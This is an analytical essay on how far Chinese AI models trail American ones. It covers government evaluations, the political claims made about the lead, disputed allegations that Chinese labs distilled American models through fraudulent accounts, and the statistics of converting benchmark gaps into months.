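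The centre is still building tests. In October it and the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and that the best got roughly 67% right. DualChem was meant to measure risk, and Scale's summary of the results didn't rank American models against Chinese ones.

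One possible reason for the silence is that the government wants to keep more of its testing secret. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported on White House moves to rein in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina then wrote to two White House officials about the reported ban on publishing. Budd (2026) praised CAISI for showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compared with American ones, and asked the officials to let it keep publishing where possible.

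CAISI published two more sets of results after the letter, on GLM-5.2 and K3, so any ban was not total. But the US government has not published a score for the general ability of K3 or its October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The government's general evidence for a clear lead ends just before K3, the release that led people to describe the lead in weeks.

Private and foreign testers have filled some of the gap, and their results mostly favour American models. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), a commentary by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), reports that K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new version and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took all of the top ten places, while K3.1 Pro was twelfth,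 down from fourth on the old version.

That is a large fall for a model that hadn't changed, and it shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of tests. 祁 nevertheless considers the revision reasonable, because a model's value now lies more in long, difficult work than in answering questions. CAISI's scores fit that argument, since Chinese models have done best there on mathematics and science questions and worst on long practical tasks. UK AISI found a smaller gap in hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro performed level with an Anthropic model about four months older on three new simulated networks.

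### What Lutnick and Trump made of the lead

In the September 2025 announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that the result "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

The second half of the first sentence is defensible for hacking and software engineering, where the gap was large, but hard to defend for general knowledge. CAISI's December table lists V3.1 at 89.0%, GPT-5 at 89.8% and Opus 4 at 90.2% on one broad test of academic subjects.

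The claim that "American AI dominates" goes further than the evaluation did. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company against four models from two American companies. It had not tested Alibaba's or Moonshot's models, and within three months it named a Moonshot model as China's best. "Dominates" also doesn't fit open-weight models very well, since V3.1 had beaten OpenAI's on most of the tests in that table. The remark about "foreign AI" would also cover French and Canadian models, and tests of DeepSeek's security are not evidence about those.

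In his Davos speech of 21 January 2026, President Trump said the United States leads China in AI "by a lot", but he cited no test. He had used the same phrase at Mar-a-Lago on 16 January, and on 13 January he told CBS that America was leading "by a tremendous amount". In *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, PolitiFact's Tuquero (2026) rated the claim "Half True", mainly because experts and industry leaders put China only a few months behind. The evidence included Demis Hassabis's estimate of six months, given the day before the Davos speech, and a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

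PolitiFact's check is sound on which country leads but less so on the size of the lead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told PolitiFact that a Chinese company usually matches the best new American model in six to 18 months, and 18 is more than a few months. Tuquero also listed no CAISI evaluation among the sources. The latest one then available, of K2 Thinking, would have confirmed that America was ahead without settling by how much. By May, Trump's supporters could have argued that the eight-month figure, and the odds it rested on, fairly counted as "a lot", though the phrase has no agreed meaning. David Sacks was more careful in Davos on the same day. Asked about the race, he said "I still think that the U.S. is in the lead" and went on to mention China's advantages, including its power generation.

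Officials have less evidence about Kimi K3 than they had about DeepSeek. The July test that Lutnick's department published supports the claim that American models were well ahead of K3 at hacking, but not a claim about K3 as a whole, because the testers examined no other skill.

Some of the members of Congress most worried about China have stopped arguing about who has the best model. The chairmen behind the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of November 2026 compare Chinese AI to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. The chairmen write that the equipment was affordable and it worked, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. They describe the pattern as a foreign technology arriving at a price Americans can't match, "with performance that is good enough", and that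 could happen even if American models kept an eight-month lead at the frontier.

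## The view that Chinese models owe their strength to copying

Other officials and executives accept that Chinese models are good but say much of the quality was taken from American ones. On 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that America's lead in frontier models averaged six to nine months. He said it could have been "a year to 18 months", twice as long, if Chinese firms had not distilled American models, as Seth reported.

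The first figure is close to what CAISI measured. The second describes something that never happened, so testing models can't check it. Better evidence would come from watching what happens as Chinese companies lose access to American models, which began in autumn 2026.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

In standard distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that rates one next word at 90% and another at 8%, which gives the student more information than the right answer alone would. A company querying Claude from outside sees only the finished text, so it has to collect many answers to train on.

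Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two main uses for the replies. A developer can train its own model directly on good answers, or have the stronger model write tens of thousands of tasks for the weaker one to practise on in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Grading helps with reinforcement learning on tasks such as essays, where a computer can't simply check the answer.

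A few thousand answers from one model can be useful for training another. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using those to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters included this example in its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

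The same review notes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model, but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power. The student model learns only from the teacher's behaviour on the questions people chose to ask. The student must also be capable already, and pretraining a model the size of K3 takes a great many chips, however it is trained afterwards.

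Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation has become "less and less impactful over time" as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts to reinforcement learning. According to SiliconANGLE, he also pointed out that if copying answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with GLM or K3 by training on their output, and nobody has. This is a good argument that distillation isn't sufficient, but Chinese companies still might not have got as far without it.

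K3's best result, beating Claude Fable 5 in Arena's front-end coding ranking, raises a similar doubt. A model trained only to imitate another would not normally surpass it, so Moonshot must have added something, whether reinforcement learning, better data or training on the outputs of several models at once.

### Why the charge is also an acknowledgement

Anyone who complains that a rival narrowed their lead by copying their product has to accept that the copy is good. David Sacks made the complaint and praised the copy in the same Fox News interview in January 2025, days after R1 came out. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and that R1 was "basically comparable in capabilities" to o1.

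Sacks also put the American lead at three to six months, more than four months before the Washington conference that made that range famous. On this earlier occasion he gave a reason for it, the four months between the releases of o1 and R1.

A US official told Reuters in 2026 that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In the week after K3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

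### The charges up to June 2026

Sacks didn't show his evidence. OpenAI's response that day was more general than his accusation. A spokesperson told Fox News that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to distil American models, but didn't name DeepSeek.

A year later, on 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI also said it had detected new methods of disguising the activity (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, OpenAI made the memo public. Outsiders could therefore read OpenAI's summary of the evidence, but not the records behind it.

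On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed each campaign to one of the companies "with high confidence", partly because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded.

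Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June. It said people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to extract responses from Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The alleged activity averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

| When Anthropic made the charge | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
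|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | More than 23 million |

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone", but it published a summary without the logs. The post includes totals, the skills each company sought, the kinds of clue that identified each company and one approximate example of a prompt.

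The most telling part of Anthropic's account is the MiniMax campaign, which Anthropic caught while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models, but a switch that large and fast looks like a company collecting training data.

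The numbers are less useful for judging how much the copying mattered. DeepSeek, the company most often accused, accounted for 150,000 exchanges, under 1% of the February total. That isn't trivial, since the Shanghai project shows that even a few thousand answers can be useful. But the count doesn't show how many of the exchanges DeepSeek trained on, or how much worse its model would have been without them. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part" on what they extracted, but its post didn't include a measurement of that part.

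The test results also don't settle whether Chinese models owe their strength to copying. Anthropic says all three companies targeted coding, tool use or reasoning over long tasks. If copying worked very well, Chinese models should be closest to American ones in those areas, but CAISI generally found them closest in mathematics and science. However, a company might well copy the skills in which it is weakest.

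Other American developers have also complained. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Tom Uren, 2026) notes that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. In written testimony for a House hearing, Yusuf Mahmood named xAI as another accuser.

### The April pledge

The White House repeated the accusation in a memo on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, using tens of thousands of accounts. If the administration had evidence beyond the American companies' own claims, it did not release it. A State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February,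 so the cable may not reflect any independent finding.

Kratsios also promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop good defensive practices, and "explore a range of measures" against offenders. Uren expected these steps to help somewhat but not to stop the copying, and thought the biggest thing missing from the memo was tighter controls on chips. That same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract key features of closed American models.

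Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Matt O'Brien's (2026) *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that separating unauthorised distillation from the huge volume of legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". The same difficulty applies to the totals of distillation exchanges that companies publish, which could include some legitimate use.

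### Did Moonshot have time to copy Fable?

Kratsios made his most specific accusation on 22 July, six days after K3's launch. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", he wrote on X, adding that Moonshot had done so to develop K3 and had taken steps to hide it. He did not publish that information. That same week Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions if proof of copying emerged, so even the administration did not treat the copying as publicly proven.

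Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought the alleged copying was close to impossible. "There's just not even frankly time, right?" he said, because Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July. K3 came out 15 days later, on 16 July.

Hancock's start date is too late. Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June, and eWeek dates the restriction on it to 12 June, so some customers were using the model before then. Even if Anthropic had released it on 1 June, Moonshot would have had at most six and a half weeks to query it before launching K3, and Fable was restricted for nearly three of those weeks.

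That is far too little time for Fable to have shaped most of K3. Pretraining a model of K3's size takes much longer, and Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of the work by June. But the final stages of training use far less data, and a company already collecting answers from Claude could have added Fable's quickly, as MiniMax's 24-hour switch suggests. Kratsios could therefore be right that Moonshot used Fable in developing K3, but the dates make it very unlikely that Fable explains why K3 is good.

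The timing objection doesn't rule out a broader version of the charge, because Moonshot could have spent much longer learning from older Claude and GPT models. The government made this broader charge in September.

### Six companies and three agencies

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of U.S. AI models, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, which is the strongest official claim so far about how much copying matters (quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

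The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its K2 and K3 models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* dates the start of Moonshot's alleged campaign to mid-2025, a year before K3 came out. It reports that the agencies also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, and StepFun of taking reasoning and coding skills that winter. By the middle of 2026, the agencies alleged, Z.ai had drawn billions of tokens out of two American models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5.

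The agencies gave more detail than any official had before, listing models, dates and methods, but they didn't publish the records that would let an outsider confirm them. They were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The word "core" has less support, because a list of the models a company queried can't show how much of its success came from the queries.

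The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. That cost may have been small. Even at a dollar each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have added only $150,000, although DeepSeek also queried other companies' models. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to develop the skills in those answers, which American companies had already paid to develop.

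Anthropic raised its count for Moonshot that month to more than 23 million exchanges, nearly seven times the February figure. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), an accusation Brockman had declined to make in July. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which is harder to obtain than their answers and more useful for training.

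### The replies from China

The accused companies have said very little. None of the six commented on The Next Web's account of the advisory, and Moonshot said nothing about Kratsios's accusation in July. Their silence could reflect guilt, legal caution or a preference for letting Beijing handle the accusations.

Beijing has replied often. China's Commerce Ministry gave its fullest answer after the accusations over K3, which the Georgetown research centre CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the charges "lack any actual evidence". It argued that some Chinese models already led the world, and that American officials had ignored this and the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

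The first complaint is fair against Kratsios's statement, since he gave no evidence, but too strong against Anthropic, which had published at least a summary. The timing argument is a good objection to the claim about Fable but a very weak one to the claim of a year-long campaign. The ministry introduced its own claim about American companies distilling Chinese models with "As we understand it" and offered no more evidence than Kratsios had.

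Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique but that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reported. They made no firm commitments. Their position was far from an admission, but it fits the published record better than a flat denial.

That record includes Chinese researchers' own papers. Besides the Shanghai project, the Reuters review found that Alibaba researchers had described in April 2025 how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers are the best evidence available outside the companies and governments. They show that the practice was open and ordinary in China, at least for small models, but not how Moonshot built K3.

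### The case for efficient engineering

Some analysts give more of the credit to engineering. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group pointed to a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of a text to every other piece. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Burke told Mia Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese companies had made these calculations about ten times less complex and got better results by concentrating on the most relevant pieces. He thought American export controls had pushed them to do this by leaving them with fewer chips.

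Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, said that in the business work his company tracks, Chinese models including GLM-5.2 handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. He still saw an American advantage on the most complex tasks.

Better engineering explains how a company with fewer chips can train and run a large model. It explains less about where the model got a particular skill, which is what the accusers care about. Both explanations can be true, since a company can design a model efficiently and train it partly on another model's answers. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters much the same, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They disagree with the three American agencies over how much it contributes, since the agencies call it the core.

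### What happens when access is cut

If copying explains most of Chinese models' strength, they should fall further behind once American companies stop answering the queries, but if it helps only a little, the lag should stay about the same. The Shanghai researchers warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The effect would take time to appear. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the lag would grow by only one month per month. An increase from Chhabra's range of six to nine months to his range of 12 to 18 months would therefore take at least half a year, and probably much longer, since nobody expects a complete stop. A change of one or two months would be hard to detect. In April 2026 DeepSeek's technical report put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, while CAISI put the best version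 about eight months behind. These estimates differ by more than any change one could expect by December.

Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy during 2026. In July Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing "millions of accounts per week". That is far more than the 25,000 or so accounts in each of the company's published cases, but it probably includes many that Anthropic closed before they had been used much.

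By late November the measures seemed to be having an effect. Z.ai missed its planned release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

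This is the best evidence yet for the copying view, because it comes from people close to the Chinese companies rather than from their American rivals. A company that didn't depend on distillation at all would have no reason to slow down. But the sources are anonymous, and they used the word "partly" for GLM-5.5.

On 23 November Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, it will be some evidence that the model's strength comes from engineering rather than copying.

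No one has really cut off Chinese developers' access to American models, either. Moonshot reportedly moved on to Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Other Chinese developers did the same, and by early December Google's Gemini had become their most popular target for distillation, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. How quickly they switched suggests that they value distillation highly. It also means that autumn 2026 tests only what happens when Chinese companies have to change which models they distil.

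The measured lag has not clearly grown. The latest figures, from the British hacking tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro and from Matt Pottinger, are no larger than those from the summer. But Moonshot probably did much of the work on K3.1 Pro before the safeguards began to have an effect, so it is too early to expect a change.

The result is even harder to interpret because chip problems alone can delay a model. DeepSeek's V4 came out late after the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's processors, Uren wrote. On 19 November a new Commerce Department rule began requiring licences before overseas data centres can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing power. Moonshot rents such capacity to train its models. If it lost all of that capacity, the company expects its major releases would come a year or more apart instead of six months, which would put Kimi K4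 around the middle of 2027. The new rule may also reduce copying, since Anthropic argues that distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips.

GLM-5.5 may be the more informative case. Z.ai appears to have missed its original date for reasons that predate the rule, and it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. One of Reuters's sources still expects the rule to delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the model is then ten months behind, the loss of Claude and the loss of Nvidia's chips will both be plausible explanations. If it is still only six months behind, it will be difficult to keep calling distillation the core of Z.ai's strategy, unless distilling from Gemini has worked as well as distilling from Claude.

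## How a gap in test scores becomes a number of months

Estimates of how many months GLM-5.5 is behind will depend partly on who makes them. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. An online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put the same model only 2.2 months behind. Both calculations are arithmetically sound, but converting test scores into months requires choosing which tests to use, how to combine the scores and which two dates to subtract.

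### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), a method from exam design, to combine the results of its tests. If two students take different exams, their scores are hard to compare because one exam may have been harder. IRT estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the full table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question.

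In the version that CAISI chose for its simplicity, every model has an ability θ (theta) and every task has a difficulty δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chance of success approaches 1 as its ability rises further above the difficulty.

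The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities θ. CAISI rescales ability to resemble the Elo ratings used in chess, so a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten and a 200-point lead by about three.

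For the May evaluation, CAISI fitted this statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Of the nine tests it ran on V4 Pro, three were in mathematics and only one, ARC-AGI-2, was in abstract reasoning, so ARC-AGI-2 counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro did well in mathematics and badly in abstract reasoning, so weighting all nine tests equally would probably have raised its score.

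Some of the benchmarks are old. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI lists Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU Pro among the "historical benchmarks" that still feed into the calculation. They help put models from different years on one scale. No single test can do this for long, because once every new model gets a nearly perfect score, the test can no longer show which of them is better. SemiAnalysis, in its history of open models, judges Llama 2, from 2023, by four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art at the time.

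Finally, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line to each country's frontier models by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines in the July report start with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason.

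### GPT-5.5 against DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 and V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28. The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, and a user would hardly notice the difference.

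The "± 28" is a 95% confidence interval. If the two models' errors are independent, the error on the gap is √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points. That puts the gap between 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio between about 11 and 18. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because both models took the same tests. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that CAISI chose unrepresentative tests.

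CAISI's scores on single benchmarks seem at first to contradict the figure of 14:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
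| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |

The table leaves out two mathematics tests on which GPT-5.5 scored 99% and 100%, because a single question on either can change the ratio greatly. The other seven ratios are all less than half of 14.

Much of the discrepancy arises because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solved half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would average 50%. If GPT-5.5's odds of success were 14 times higher on every task, it would solve the easy ones 99% of the time and the hard ones 61% of the time, and average 80%. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages would be only 4, although it is 14 on each task. IRT uses results from individual tasks, so it can estimate the larger ratio.

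That explanation works well for hacking but less well for SWE-Bench Verified. To get a ratio of 1.5 there, nearly every task would have to be either trivial or almost impossible for both models. More likely, GPT-5.5's advantage really is smaller at fixing software faults than at rewriting whole programs. CAISI's formula can't represent this, because it gives each model a single ability level for all tasks. The figure of 14 is a reasonable summary of the mix of tasks CAISI chose, but the separate scores are more useful to a company that needs a model for one particular job.

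### Why faster progress shortens the lag

Dividing the gap in points by the number of points the best American models gain each month gives the gap in months. If a Chinese model trails by 400 points and the American models gain 50 points a month, it is eight months behind. If they gain 100 points a month, it is only four months behind, even though the gap in ability is the same.

CAISI's figures give a rough idea of how fast scores actually rose. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so GPT-5 should have scored around 800. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5, which scored about 460 points higher, on 23 April 2026. That is a gain of about 54 points a month over eight and a half months. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score is equivalent to only about two weeks, so statistical noise cannot explain why one count puts the gap at eight months and another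 at 2.2.

The research group Epoch AI uses a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration in April 2024. In another analysis, it estimated that scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A 7-point gap is six months at the faster rate but 14 months at the slower one.

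America's lead can grow in points while staying the same in months, so two people can disagree about whether it is growing and both be right. If China stays exactly seven months behind while American progress speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year, the gap in ability more than doubles, from 3.5 points to about 8.

### Which dates to subtract

CAISI measured the gap in two ways and got roughly eight months both times. The first measurement is the age of GPT-5, the nearest American equivalent. The second is the horizontal distance between the two countries' trend lines.

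An unusually good or bad release has less effect on the distance between the lines. But that distance is the typical lag over the whole period, and perhaps no single model was exactly that far behind. The age of the nearest equivalent is easier to understand, but companies release models at intervals, so a small change in score can move the match to a model several months newer. This may be another reason why GLM-5.2, which scored much like V4 Pro, was estimated to be six months behind.

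The number of months can depend heavily on which American model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's data, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. K2.6 was more than eight months behind if the gap is counted from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November 2025.

A third approach is to count the days since an American model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as each open-weight model to the day that open-weight model's weights became public. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, used scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests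 from one version to the next.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index when Moonshot posted its weights on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot already offered the model through its own service on 23 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

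All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 52 days measure how quickly Moonshot caught up. The 64 days are relevant to someone who needs to run the model on their own machines. The 93 days measure how old the best freely downloadable level of ability was in early December.

Raschka's method puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind o1-preview, which OpenAI introduced on 12 September 2024. David Sacks gave the same four-month gap as the reason for his estimate of "three to six months".

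Raschka puts Kimi K3, the model that started the talk of "weeks", 95 days behind American models. Some early rankings placed K3 above Claude Opus 4.8 and just below Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. By those rankings, K3 was about five weeks behind when it launched on 16 July. But the Progress Index puts K3 at a level American models had reached by 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Raschka also counts the lag up to the release of K3's weights, which adds 11 days. "Weeks" was therefore defensible on the early rankings, but K3 was about three months behind on this broader index.

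### Why the published counts disagree

The seven-month lag that PolitiFact used to check Trump's "by a lot" claim is an average from Epoch AI. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long ago the leading American model had last been no better than it. Epoch treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

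The average lag across all days is usually longer than the lag measured only on release days. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every four months, and each one is three months behind on the day it appears. The lag then grows from three months to seven before the next release, and averages five. Epoch's average includes this growth between releases, but Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro does not, because it measures the lag at release.

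Epoch's seven-month average includes older gaps. The largest, 14 months, dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Matt Pottinger gave the same seven-month figure in December 2026, but Epoch's data ended a year earlier, before V4 Pro and K3 existed.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. The best open-weight models were Chinese, but this isn't strictly a comparison between countries. Epoch also used a more generous definition of catching up, under which an open model could score lower than a closed one and still count as level with it. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and the open model had to come out ahead in at least 5% of them.

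If Epoch had required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Dividing the average gap over the same period, 8 ECI points, by 14 points a year gives almost seven months. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months. Four is the right number for when one can no longer be confident that the older American model was better, and six is right for when the Chinese model actually scored higher.

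Epoch's figure for hacking is also higher than four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Lee and Barry, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April. In April, according to UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. GLM-5.3 still seems to be below the level those models reached, and the lag will grow by a day every day until an open-weight model reaches it.

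The British testers' results show that the gap also depends on the type of hacking task. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, according to issue 465 of *Import AI*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. On a long simulated attack that required chaining many skills together, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. On the same simulation, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

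Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap doesn't contradict Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, because Epoch measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability in October, while Raschka measured the general ability of K3.1 Pro, a newer model from another company, in December. The gap isn't always smaller in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly, on which open models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

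The two figures for V4 Pro are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same model in the same spring. The tracker counted its 2.2 months from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a February 2026 model that was the earliest closed model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI rated Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, about 200 points above V4 Pro, which means Opus's odds of solving a task were roughly three times as good. Changing the counting rule wouldn't remove that difference, because the two sets of tests produce different estimates of how good V4 Pro is.

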